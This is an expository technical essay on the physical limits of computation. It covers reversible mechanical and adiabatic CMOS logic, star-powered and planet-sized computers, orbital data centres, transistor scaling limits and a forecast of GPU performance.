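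### Links and rotary joints

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who has worked on molecular manufacturing, suggested that nearly reversible operation at a slower clock speed could reduce the energy per instruction in Drexler's design at least a hundredfold. In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), Merkle, Freitas and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism that replaces sliding rods with stiff bars that turn on pivots.

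The basic part in Merkle and colleagues' design is a lock, which has two inputs. Either input can move, but once one has moved, the geometry of the bars prevents the other from moving. A second part, the balance, is a bar with a pivot in the middle and one at each end. When the clock pushes on the middle and a lock holds one end, the other end moves. The input bits determine which end is locked and therefore which end moves. Merkle's group shows how to combine locks and balances into NAND gates, memory and a reversible Fredkin gate.

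In the molecular version, the bars are carbon nanotubes and the pivots are single chemical bonds. The part they drew atom by atom has 120,695 atoms and measures 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres. They estimate that a joint turning by about one radian at 100 million cycles a second would dissipate 2.4 × 10^-27 joules, and that a whole lock would dissipate about ten times as much. This would allow about 4 × 10^25 lock operations per joule. If each FLOP counts as 1,000 bit operations, that is about 30 billion times the number of bit operations an H100 does per joule.

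The friction figure comes from simulations of a rotor held only by its own joints. In a real gate, the rotor would also be attached to other bars, and nearby rotors could affect one another. Merkle and colleagues expect the extra bars could reduce some unwanted motion, but they have not simulated a complete computer, and they say no working system exists. They also offer designs for larger versions, made either from 3D-printed parts on pegboard or from micromachined silicon. With the silicon process they consider, a chip 2.8 centimetres square could hold the equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971.

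Friction in the joints would probably not be the largest loss. Merkle and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that half the mass of the lock moves at up to 6.28 metres a second. This would give the lock 1.8 × 10^-20 joules of kinetic energy, over 700,000 times what the joints dissipate. The clock has to supply this energy and take it back on every stroke. If it recovered 99.9 per cent, the 0.1 per cent lost would still be more than 700 times the friction loss, and the machine would do 40 million times as many operations per joule as an H100, rather than 30 billion times as many.

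Errors would also limit Drexler's computer, as they do Lloyd's laptop, because the machine must erase the information left over from correcting them. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit equals the friction loss of about 120,000 lock operations. A machine that had to erase more than one bit per 120,000 operations would therefore use more energy on errors than on friction.

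### Why slower switching saves energy

Merkle and colleagues calculate that the energy their mechanism loses per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. The product of the two is about 10^-34 joule-seconds, so an operation that takes ten times as long loses a tenth as much energy. The same inverse relationship holds for electronic circuits, so reversible computing can be tried on ordinary chips.

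In a CMOS chip, a wire represents 1 when it is charged and 0 when it is not. If a wire with capacitance C is suddenly connected to a supply at voltage V, the circuit loses ½CV² as heat, whatever its resistance. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, the current is only CV/t. A current I flowing through a resistance R for a time t produces I²Rt of heat, so the loss is

E = CV² × RC/t,

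provided that t is much longer than RC. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. The charge must also drain away gradually, and to do that, the circuit needs a signal elsewhere that still indicates whether the wire is charged. That is why a fully adiabatic circuit has to use reversible logic.

Take a wire with a capacitance of 10^-15 farads, a supply of one volt and a resistance of 10,000 ohms. Sudden switching loses 5 × 10^-16 joules. Transistors also leak a little current even when they are off, and the longer a step takes, the more energy leaks away. With a leakage of 10^-10 watts, the losses are:

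| Switching time | Lost in resistance (J) | Lost to leakage (J) | Total (J) | Saving over sudden switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 10^-17 | 10^-19 | 1.01 × 10^-17 | 50 times |
| 10 nanoseconds | 10^-18 | 10^-18 | 2 × 10^-18 | 250 times |
| 100 nanoseconds | 10^-19 | 10^-17 | 1.01 × 10^-17 | 50 times |

The best speed is the one at which the two losses are equal. Beyond that point, slowing down wastes energy.

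Lengthening each step from 1 to 10 nanoseconds reduces the energy it uses fivefold, but the computer then needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. If chips are expensive, the extra circuits cost more than the electricity they save. At its maximum of 700 watts, an H100 uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours in five years, which would cost $3,100 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if slower circuits used no electricity, the savings would not pay for nine more chips unless each cost less than about $340. Reversible computing makes more economic sense where heat prevents a chip from using all the transistors it already has.

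### Reversible chips in silicon

*Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) makes that argument for future chips. Frank was then at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that had been designing adiabatic circuits since 2017. According to the industry's roadmap, chips will have many more transistors per square centimetre by 2037, but the transistors will be only about twice as efficient, so designers would have to slow most of them down or leave them idle to stay within the power limit. Frank and Edwards used the roadmap's figures to calculate how much more switching a chip could do adiabatically within the same limit. The gain was up to 21 times at standard voltages and 104 times at optimised ones. It reached about 400 times when conventional and adiabatic circuits both ran at the best voltage for adiabatic switching.

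These preliminary calculations cover only raw switching and leave out the extra operations that reversible programs need. The largest gain applies to chips that each give off only a hundredth of a watt, and it would take 70,000 such chips to give off the 700 watts of one H100. Frank and Edwards hope to stack many layers of circuits in one package, which would save space, but manufacturers would still have to make every layer.

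The rising and falling supply voltage has to come from a circuit that recovers the energy it sends out. Sandia's team designed a resonator that does this by moving energy back and forth between coils and capacitors. It combines several frequencies to produce a wave with flat tops and sloping sides. In simulations with a simple load, it had a quality factor of about 3,000, meaning it lost about 0.2 per cent of its stored energy per cycle. A resonator that good would allow energy savings of a few hundredfold, but the team had not yet built a prototype. Sandia had sent a test chip of adiabatic logic to be manufactured in August 2020, but the gains Frank and Edwards present are all calculated or simulated.

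Frank has since joined Vaire Computing, a British company that has built a chip with both a resonator and reversible logic. The chip, Ice River, was made with an ordinary 22-nanometre CMOS process. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in tests in August 2025, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, at 500 million cycles a second. If the factor is the ratio of energy used without recovery to energy used with it, the capacitors, which do not compute anything, saved 44 per cent, and the adding circuit saved 29 per cent, which agrees with the figure in Science News.

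These results show that a chip can recover more energy than its resonator wastes, but not yet that a reversible processor would beat a good conventional one. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder and chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. Vaire intends its second chip to be competitive in performance, power and area.

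Vaire has claimed more than it has measured. In May 2025 it said that early tests showed it could halve the electricity needed for many computations, including those used in AI, though Kahn (2025) noted in *Fortune* that nobody had independently verified this. Vaire promises a route to production chips this decade in its profile for the AI Infra Summit, an industry conference, and expects all computing to be reversible within 15 years. Existing factories can already make its chips, so it does not need molecular manufacturing. But a 29 per cent saving on an adder is far below the 400-fold gain that Frank and Edwards calculated, and even further below that of the molecular designs.

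## Computers powered by a star, and data centres in orbit

Authors estimate what a planet-sized computer could do by scaling up the figures for one small device, such as Drexler's processor, which would be smaller than most bacteria. The available matter limits the number of devices, and multiplying that number by the speed of each device gives one estimate of total operations per second. Dividing the available power in watts by the joules needed per operation gives another. The lower estimate is the limit, and for very large machines it is usually the one based on power.

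### From a sugar cube to a planet

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from a philosophy paper, Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), which argues that at least one of three claims is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before reaching technological maturity, mature civilisations almost never simulate their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. The argument works only if mature civilisations have enough computing power to make simulated people far outnumber real ones.

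Nick Bostrom, who was then at Yale, supports this with two figures. A computer of Drexler's type could perform 10^21 instructions a second in the space of a sugar cube, not counting the space for cooling and power supply. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations a second, a figure he takes from the American futurist Robert Bradbury. The version published in 2003, also called *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, keeps both figures.

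Bradbury based the second figure on available power. According to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026), he divided 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, by 10^-16 joules per operation, roughly what rod logic would need, which gives 10^42 operations a second. Multiplying the first figure by the Earth's volume, about 10^27 sugar cubes, would give 10^48 instructions a second. But at Drexler's 60 nanowatts per processor, each cube would use 60 kilowatts, and together they would need 160,000 times the Sun's output.

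The 10^42 figure therefore assumes a star's power as well as a planet's mass. The builders would have to take the planet apart and spread it around the star, because a sphere the size of Jupiter would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate 10^26 watts. That is more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

Bostrom's conclusion still holds after this correction. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, and that all of human mental history took 10^32 to 10^35 operations, which his planetary computer could perform in less than a ten-millionth of a second. Counting directly gives a higher total, because 100 billion people living for 50 years each would need about 10^34 to 10^37 operations. But even a computer that ran only on the sunlight the Earth absorbs, 1.2 × 10^17 watts, could do 10^33 operations a second at Bradbury's efficiency,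 and would complete this larger total in between 12 seconds and three and a half hours. The hardware estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of a billion without much affecting the argument, provided that the brain estimates are roughly right.

### Shells within shells

*Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) describes a computer built as nested shells around a star and named after Russian nesting dolls. The design develops the physicist Freeman Dyson's suggestion that a civilisation could surround its star with solar collectors. The innermost shell absorbs starlight, uses the energy to compute and gives off waste heat. The next shell runs on that heat at a lower temperature, and so on outwards, with each shell made of materials suited to its temperature.

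In a mailing-list post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), Bradbury estimated that nested shells could use 80 to 90 per cent of a star's energy, compared with about 30 per cent for a single shell. He was arguing against the "Jupiter brain", a solid computer the size of a planet. It would melt if it used all of a star's power, and it would waste much of its energy pumping coolant.

The benefit of nesting shells depends on what limits the computer. If each shell is an ideal heat engine, it can turn a fraction 1 − T_out/T_in of the heat it receives into work. Computing turns that work back into heat, so the star's full power P passes on to the next shell. A single shell at 300 kelvin around a star at 5,800 kelvin gets 0.95P of work. Two shells, at 1,000 and 300 kelvin, get 0.83P and 0.70P, or 1.53P in total, because they use the same energy twice. If every operation uses a fixed 10^-16 joules,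 the second shell raises computing output by 61 per cent.

At the Landauer limit it adds nothing. An erasure costs more in the hotter shell, and the total for both arrangements is

(P / k ln 2) × (1/300 − 1/5,800).

The temperature of the middle shell cancels out. Gurses cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that also found little advantage in nesting at this limit.

### What the Sun's output would buy

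The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts. Dividing that by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit at 300 kelvin gives 1.4 × 10^47 erasures a second. Present hardware would perform far fewer operations with the same power. Gurses gives figures for a logic gate, the American supercomputer El Capitan and an Nvidia H200 server, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and performs about 8 × 10^15 16-bit FLOPs a second. The figures in the table hold only if all of the Sun's output reaches the computers as usable power.

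| What counts as one operation | Energy (J) | Operations per second | Orders of magnitude below the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit erased at the Landauer limit, 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1.4 × 10^47 | 0 |
| One operation of Bradbury's processors | 10^-16 | 4 × 10^42 | 4.5 |
| One switch of a current logic gate | 6.5 × 10^-16 | 6 × 10^41 | 5.4 |
| One bit of a 16-bit result, H200 server | 8 × 10^-14 | 5 × 10^39 | 7.4 |
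| One bit of a 64-bit result, El Capitan | 2.6 × 10^-13 | 1.5 × 10^39 | 8.0 |
| One 16-bit FLOP, H200 server | 1.3 × 10^-12 | 3 × 10^38 | 8.6 |

The last row is 440 million times lower than the first, a gap of about 8.6 orders of magnitude. About 5.4 of these are the gap between the physical limit and a single gate. The remaining three and a bit are the gap between a single gate and a FLOP on a complete server, because a FLOP takes many switches and the server also uses energy for memory, wires and cooling.

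Gurses puts power and efficiency on one scale. The unit is the "control operation", which sets one bit of matter to a chosen value whatever its previous value was. A civilisation's score is K + B, where

K = (log10 P − 6)/10 and B = (1/10) log10(ε₀/ε).

P is its power in watts, ε is its energy per operation, and ε₀ is Landauer's minimum at 2.725 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. One extra point means ten billion times as many operations a second. People use about 1.9 × 10^13 watts, which gives K = 0.73. Today's logic gates give B = −0.78, including the energy lost in generating electricity. If all the world's energy went into switching gates, they could switch 1.3 × 10^28 times a second.

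Since 1950, nearly all the growth in computing has come from efficiency. Between ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and El Capitan, the energy used per operation fell by 12.7 orders of magnitude, while the world's energy supply grew by only 0.8. On Gurses's figures, the efficiency of irreversible gates at room temperature can improve by at most another 5.7 orders of magnitude. Unless computers become reversible, further growth on the scale of the past 75 years would therefore have to come mainly from more energy. Capturing the Sun's whole output would increase the power supply by 13.3 orders of magnitude.

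### Delay, gravity and heat

A single fast machine needs more than power. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg (1999) lists four main factors that constrain very large computers: how densely processors and memory can be packed, how fast they work, how long signals take to travel between them, and how much energy they need.

Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross a sphere with a radius of 6,000 kilometres. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg concludes that a computer of this size could keep all its parts synchronised at no more than about 25 cycles a second. At a billion cycles a second, the radius could be no more than 15 centimetres. A larger computer can still run fast if it consists of small units that mostly work independently, making it more like the internet than a single processor.

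Gravity limits how large a solid machine can be. The pressure at the centre of a uniform sphere is

p = 2πGρ²R²/3,

where ρ is its density and R its radius. Sandberg assumes that diamond collapses when squeezing two atoms together takes as much work as breaking the bond between them. With 6 × 10^-19 joules per bond and atoms 1.54 × 10^-10 metres apart, that happens at about 1.6 × 10^11 pascals, so a diamond sphere can have a radius of at most 9,760 kilometres, one and a half times the Earth's. Halving the density doubles the possible radius and quadruples the mass, at the price of longer delays.

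Sandberg's example of a planet-sized computer, "Zeus", is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Wiring fills almost all of it, leaving a layer of processors only 1,350 metres thick at the surface. He gives it 5 × 10^37 processing units and up to 10^49 operations a second. But only about 5 × 10^28 units of the size he specifies, 0.3 millimetres across, would fit in that layer. At his rate of one operation per picosecond each, they would perform about 5 × 10^40 operations a second in total, though the total could be higher if each unit contained many processors working in parallel.

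Zeus runs at 4 kelvin, where its surface can radiate only 10^10 watts, which limits it to erasing 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second. Even at the lower speed, it could erase only one bit for every 200 million operations, so almost all its operations would have to be reversible. Sandberg's other main example is a swarm of machines around a star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The swarm could erase about 8 × 10^45 bits a second, but a signal between two of its parts would take 11 minutes on average.

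The blog post gives a general rule for spheres that cool only through their surface. The largest radius is

R = 3σT^4/P,

where P is now the heat produced per cubic metre. For hardware that could survive 3,600 kelvin and gave off 100 watts per cubic centimetre, this is 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain it is 2 kilometres, but only 10 centimetres if the machine must stay at 300 kelvin. Slowing down helps a great deal. In nearly reversible circuits, running at 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold, so the sphere can be a thousand times wider and do about 30 million times as many operations in total.

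### Waiting for a colder universe

A colder computer can erase more bits per joule, but it needs a larger radiator. Gurses calculates that a sphere radiating 10^26 watts at 300 kelvin needs a radius of 1.3 × 10^11 metres, a little less than the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 3 kelvin, the computer could erase 100 times as many bits with the same power, but the sphere's radius would have to be about 18,000 times as large, or 2.3 × 10^15 metres.

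Sandberg found that a single shell around a star would erase the most bits per second if it ran at twice the temperature of the sky, or about 6 kelvin. Around the Sun, this shell would have a radius of 6.8 × 10^14 metres. He states its capacity as 1.2 × 10^50 erasures a second, but his own formula gives 3.5 × 10^48. The 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of planetary material he counts as available would cover the shell with only 29 milligrams per square metre.

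A civilisation could instead save its energy until the universe gets colder. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), by Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, suggests that this could explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Older civilisations may be aestivating, or lying dormant, as some animals do through a hot summer.

By Landauer's formula, one joule is enough to erase 3.8 × 10^22 bits at 2.725 kelvin, the current temperature of the background radiation. The radiation cools as the universe expands, but the temperature does not fall to zero. An expanding universe of this kind has a horizon, and light from beyond it can never reach an observer. The horizon has a temperature of ħH/2πk, where H is the rate of expansion. At today's rate, this is about 2.6 × 10^-30 kelvin, and one joule would be enough to erase 4 × 10^52 bits, about 10^30 times as many as now.

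Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the conclusion. Bennett is the Charles Bennett who showed how to compute without erasing at every step. They object to the assumption that a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending heat into the sky. That may be true in the distant future, but the universe today is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy and can absorb more.

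A row of magnets that all point up can serve as blank memory. A computer can swap each unwanted random bit for one of the ordered ones, leaving the magnets disordered and its own memory clean. Each magnet absorbs one bit whether the sky is at 3 kelvin or 10^-30 kelvin. Waiting as the universe cools does not increase the number of bits the magnets can absorb, so aliens would not need to be inactive now.

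The reply is consistent with Landauer's formula. Storing energy and later releasing it as heat into a colder sky does allow a civilisation more erasures. But the 10^30 multiplier applies only to that way of disposing of entropy, and not to reversible steps. Gurses uses a broader limit, in which the number of control operations per second cannot exceed the rate at which a civilisation disposes of entropy, divided by k ln 2, whether the entropy goes into heat, ordered matter or some other store. Aestivation therefore needs a further reason why aliens would leave today's ordered matter unused if it is to explain why we see no signs of them.

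### A data centre in orbit

Data centres in orbit would use the same source of power on a much smaller scale. We can estimate their size from a stated power and a few assumptions. Gurses lists a planned campus of 400,000 Nvidia GB200 processors that would draw 1.2 gigawatts. Suppose its owners instead put it in an orbit with constant sunlight.

Sunlight near the Earth carries 1,361 watts per square metre. Solar panels that are 30 per cent efficient would turn that into 408 watts, so the campus would need 2.9 square kilometres of panels, equal to a square 1.7 kilometres on each side.

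Nearly all of the 1.2 gigawatts ends up as heat that the campus must radiate away. A flat black panel at 300 kelvin radiates 918 watts per square metre of panel, counting both faces. The radiators would cover 1.3 square kilometres, or 0.7 if they ran at 350 kelvin (77 °C). Real radiators would have to be larger, because they also absorb some heat from the Earth and the Sun. The chips must also be hotter than the radiators for heat to flow from the chips to the radiators.

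The launch mass is much less certain because it depends on engineering. If panels and radiators weighed between 1 and 5 kilograms per square metre, the 4.2 square kilometres would weigh 4,200 to 21,000 tonnes. At an assumed 13 kilograms per kilowatt, which is typical of machines built for use on the ground, the servers would add about 16,000 tonnes. A rocket that carried 100 tonnes would need about 200 to 370 flights to launch it all. The structure, the pumps and any radiation shielding would increase the mass and the number of flights, while lighter servers would reduce both.

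Moving to orbit gives access to more sunlight but does not make a chip more efficient. To use as much power in orbit as people now use for everything, 1.9 × 10^13 watts, operators would need about 47,000 square kilometres of solar panels and 21,000 of radiators. Even at one kilogram per square metre, the panels and radiators alone would have a mass of nearly 70 million tonnes. At the efficiency of an H200 server, the computers would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOPs a second.

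## How small a transistor can get

For decades, chipmakers reduced the energy per operation mainly by shrinking transistors. How much further ordinary chips can improve therefore depends partly on how small a transistor can get before it stops working.

### What goes wrong as transistors shrink

The switch in almost every chip is a field-effect transistor. It has two terminals, the source and the drain, joined by a strip of silicon called the channel. A conductor called the gate sits over the channel, separated from it by a thin insulator called the gate dielectric. When the gate has no voltage, the channel is an energy barrier that electrons from the source rarely cross. A voltage on the gate lowers the barrier and lets current flow.

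The gate is a small capacitor, and charging and discharging it uses energy CV², where C is its capacitance and V the supply voltage. Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni (2014), in *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations*, point out that capacitance falls in proportion to a transistor's size. If the voltage falls in proportion too, the switching energy falls with the cube of the size. They estimate that this energy fell from 123 × 10^-15 joules in a 1994 Pentium with 800-nanometre features to 0.03 × 10^-15 joules in the 32-nanometre chips of 2010 and 2011. The energy fell 4,000-fold as feature size fell 25-fold, which is less than the 15,600-fold reduction the cube rule would have given.

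Smaller transistors also leak more current. An electron without enough energy to climb over a barrier can still tunnel through it, and the probability rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. Electrons can tunnel along a short channel or through a thin gate dielectric. According to Markov, the dielectric was only several atoms thick by 2014. At that thickness, a few missing atoms change how a transistor behaves. Manufacturers also add impurity atoms to silicon to control how it conducts, and a tiny transistor contains so few of them that their random positions make each transistor slightly different.

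Wires get slower as they get thinner. If a wire's width and height shrink to 70 per cent of their original size and its length stays the same, its resistance doubles and its capacitance barely changes, so a signal takes about twice as long to travel along it. Electrons also scatter off the rough edges of very thin wires, which raises the resistance further. Chipmakers responded by adding layers of wiring, from four layers of similar wires in 2000 to as many as 16, with some wires up to 32 times as thick as others. Even so, Markov reported in 2014 that 50 to 80 per cent of the gates in high-performance chips were repeaters, which strengthen signals travelling along wires.

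*Minimum Energy of Computing* estimates that switching transistors accounted for about 94 per cent of the energy used by the 1994 Pentium, but only about 30 per cent of that used by a 2011 Intel Core i7, as wires and leakage came to use a larger share.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Until about 2004, chipmakers could pack in more transistors and run them faster without making each square centimetre of chip hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It depends on lowering the voltage as the transistors shrink. The table shows what happens when every dimension shrinks to 70 per cent of its original length and the clock speeds up to match.

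| Quantity, relative to the previous generation | Voltage also falls to 70% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per square centimetre | 1 | 2.04 |

Voltage could not keep falling because electrons have thermal energy. The probability that an electron has enough of it to cross a barrier of height E_b is

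p = e^(−E_b/kT).

At 300 kelvin, lowering the barrier by 0.06 electronvolts makes an electron ten times as likely to cross it. (An electronvolt is the energy one electron gains from one volt.) The voltage at which a transistor turns on is its threshold voltage. Lowering it by 0.1 volts therefore increases this leakage almost fiftyfold. The supply voltage has to exceed the threshold by some margin for the transistor to be fast and reliable, and Markov reported that supply voltages had settled between 0.5 and 2 volts.

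In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because its high power density would have required awkward cooling. Chipmakers turned to several slower cores working in parallel. An H100 runs at less than 2 gigahertz, while a Pentium 4 from 2003 ran at 3.2. Markov also describes "dark silicon", the part of a chip that has to stay switched off to keep the rest cool, and cites an extrapolation that this part would soon reach 99 per cent of the chip.

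### The smallest possible switch

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, calculated the minimum size of any switch that stores a bit as an electron's position. Their model has two wells with a barrier between them. In a transistor, the wells are the source and the drain, and the barrier is the channel.

The barrier's minimum height depends on the error rate. If an electron has a 50 per cent chance of crossing by accident, its position no longer stores anything. Setting p to 0.5 in the formula above gives a minimum height of kT ln 2. This equals Landauer's limit, although that limit is an amount of heat rather than the height of a barrier.

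The uncertainty principle then gives the barrier's width a and the switching time t:

a = ħ/√(2mE_b) and t = ħ/E_b,

where m is the electron's mass. At 300 kelvin, the width is 1.5 nanometres and the time 0.04 picoseconds. If each switch takes up a square of side a, 4.7 × 10^13 of them fit in a square centimetre. When they all switch at full speed, the power per square centimetre is

E_b/(a²t) = 3.7 megawatts.

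Allowing for tunnelling raises the figure to between 5 and 10 megawatts per square centimetre. The Sun's surface gives off about 6,000 watts per square centimetre. Experimenters had removed 790 watts per square centimetre from silicon by pumping water through tiny channels in it, and Zhirnov and colleagues considered several hundred watts per square centimetre practical for a flat chip.

Heat therefore limits such a chip before size does. With 500 watts per square centimetre of cooling, fully packed switches could run at about 3.7 gigahertz, less than 1/7,000 of their maximum speed. In this model, designers can make the switches faster only by spacing them out or leaving some idle, whereas Dennard scaling had improved density and speed together.

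The width of 1.5 nanometres is only a rough scale. The chance of tunnelling through a rectangular barrier is approximately

p = e^(−2a√(2mE_b)/ħ),

which at the minimum width is 14 per cent. *Minimum Energy of Computing* uses a form of the uncertainty principle that gives a width π times as large, where the chance is 0.2 per cent. For a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts in silicon, where electrons behave as if they had a fifth of their normal mass, it puts the shortest channel at about 4.5 nanometres. A 9-nanometre channel would reduce the chance to three in a million. In a later talk, Zhirnov, Meade and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoscale Memories*, put the limit for electron-based devices at 5 to 7 nanometres. Heavier particles tunnel less, so a switch that moved atoms could be smaller.

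### What a reliable bit costs

A computer with a 50 per cent error rate would be useless. Suppose each of an H100's 80 billion transistors had one chance to fail per clock cycle. For the chip to average one error a year, the probability of each failure would have to be about 2 × 10^-28, which requires an energy barrier of 64 kT. A full switching cycle uses about three times the barrier's energy, because the circuit has to lower the barrier, give the electron enough energy to move, and raise the barrier again. The total is about 190 kT, or 280 times Landauer's minimum. At that energy, 500 watts of cooling would limit the fully packed chip to about 13 megahertz.

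Real transistors use far more, as the following figures show. All except the 190 kT come from *Minimum Energy of Computing*.

| What the energy pays for | Energy per bit (kT) |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at Landauer's limit | 0.7 |
| One switching cycle at the edge of failure | about 3 |
| The same, with one electron sent to each of four other gates | over 6 |
| One switching cycle with one error a year on the whole chip | about 190 |
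| A real transistor of the 32-nanometre generation | 7,250 |
| A real circuit of that generation | 24,150 |

A real gate moves many electrons because one is too few for reliable communication. Charging the wires also takes energy: even at the lowest voltage that can carry a distinguishable signal, a wire one centimetre long needs about 10^-16 joules, or 10,000 times the energy of the minimal switch. To hold an electron for ten years, a memory cell needs an energy barrier of at least about 50 kT.

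These figures assume the circuit loses the barrier's energy every time it switches, which adiabatic circuits like Sandia's and Vaire's are designed to avoid. *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata* (Lent, Liu and Lu, 2006) covers molecular circuits that work on the same principle. A barrier has to be high to prevent errors, but its height does not set a minimum for how much heat the circuit must give off.

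### A forecast for graphics processors

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* turns a limit on transistor size into a forecast of speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, fitted a formula to 1,948 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. It counts FP32 operations per second, excluding tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole matrices:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 log10(cores) − 0.397 log10(size),

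where size is the manufacturing process in nanometres. Doubling the number of cores multiplies performance by 1.89, and halving the size multiplies it by 1.32. For an H100, with 16,896 cores and a process labelled 4 nanometres, the formula gives about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Nvidia's own figure is 6.7 × 10^13, so the formula worked fairly well on a chip released after the data ended.

The forecast extends past trends in transistor size and the number of cores until each reaches a limit. The limit on transistor size is at least about 0.7 nanometres and probably below 3. Once transistors stop shrinking, performance can still rise if designers divide the same number of transistors among more cores, until the cores become too small to work well. Epoch AI estimates that point from past chips, which had at least 600,000 transistors per core. The median date for reaching the limit is 2030 for transistor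 size and 2033 for the number of cores, and performance levels off between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s.

This ceiling depends more on the number of cores than on the 0.7-nanometre transistor size. At that size, the formula gives 10^14 FLOP/s for about 16,000 cores and 10^15 for about 200,000. Epoch AI got a higher ceiling of 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s when it extrapolated from typical GPUs instead of the best ones. But typical chips cannot end up faster than the best, and Epoch AI trusts the forecast for the best chips more.

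AMD's MI355X, released in 2025, is already within the forecast range, at 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s in FP32. If the best chips kept doubling in speed every 2.69 years, as in Epoch AI's data, they would reach 10^15 FLOP/s in about 2033. But the MI355X combines eight computing dies (separate pieces of silicon) stacked on top of other dies, and the model does not account for three-dimensional designs.

The forecast's ceiling applies only to ordinary FP32 arithmetic, so low-precision figures above it don't show that the forecast has failed. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16, some 15 times its FP32 rate. An FP32 multiplier needs nearly five times as many gates as an FP16 multiplier because it handles 24 significant bits rather than 11. Most of the remaining difference comes from the tensor cores, which Epoch AI left out. AI developers benefit from both lower precision and tensor cores, so the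 computation available for AI can exceed the FP32 ceiling.

The size limit has a weak basis. The 0.7 nanometres is the width of a fin in a 2020 prototype, but the model applies it to the process label. Epoch AI acknowledges that the label is not a physical measurement and uses it because it has closely tracked transistor size. However, chips now sold as 3-nanometre have gates more than 10 nanometres long. The model also doesn't explicitly account for heat, although at an H100's efficiency, a GPU performing 10^15 FP32 operations a second would use about 10 kilowatts.

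The forecast also greatly overstates how much computation a dollar would buy. Its figure for the best GPUs is 10^22 to 10^23 FLOPs per dollar over three years, but that is the total output of one GPU running at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for that long. If the GPU cost $10,000, a dollar would buy 10^18 to 10^19 FLOPs.

### What happened to earlier limits

One paper from 2000, which Epoch AI lists among published size limits, concluded that a practical gate insulator made of silicon oxide could be no thinner than 1.3 nanometres. The oxide itself needed 0.7 nanometres, and the roughness of its surfaces added 0.6. Chipmakers avoided this limit by changing the material. An insulator with five times the dielectric constant gives the same capacitance at five times the thickness, so the layer no longer had to be so thin.

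Engineers also changed the transistor's shape. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around it, which gives the gate better control and reduces both leakage and variation. Markov credits this design with extending transistor scaling by several generations. Engineers got around the limit by changing the design it assumed, as they did when they used lasers to print features smaller than the classical optical limit.

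Zhirnov and colleagues expected in 2003 that shrinking transistors would become very difficult at the 22-nanometre generation and beyond. The industry's roadmap then scheduled that generation for 2016, with gates 9 nanometres long. By 2014 manufacturers had reached the generation labelled 14 nanometres, but with gates about 20 nanometres long. The prediction was wrong about the labels and the density of transistors. Gates in commercial chips have not become short enough to disprove the prediction about gate length, or the minimum channel lengths of 3 to 7 nanometres that other researchers calculated.

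Some forecasts were too optimistic because they overlooked physical limits. The prediction of 10-gigahertz processors, for example, failed mainly because of heat. An Intel researcher's 1995 warning that wires had become the real constraint on fast chips has held up better. Markov notes that gate delays were larger than wire delays until 2000, but that wires have become slower relative to gates with each generation since.

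### Stacked transistors and new materials

The industry's 2022 roadmap, which Epoch AI quotes, projected that the shrinking of chip dimensions would level off around 2028. Chipmakers have therefore been changing the transistor's structure again. In the newest designs, the channel is a stack of several thin silicon sheets, each surrounded by the gate. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of such transistors in late 2025. Chipmakers could next stack one transistor on top of another, which increases density without shortening the gate.

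Stacking also shortens wires, but this has a limited effect on speed. Markov cites a rule for parallel computing under which a three-dimensional machine with unlimited layers could finish a job of 10^12 steps only about ten times as fast as a flat one. Real stacks have few layers, and each added layer produces more heat. Zhirnov and colleagues cite a theoretical cooling rate of 10 kilowatts per square centimetre for three-dimensional systems, but warn that the extra heat from the components would offset the gain.

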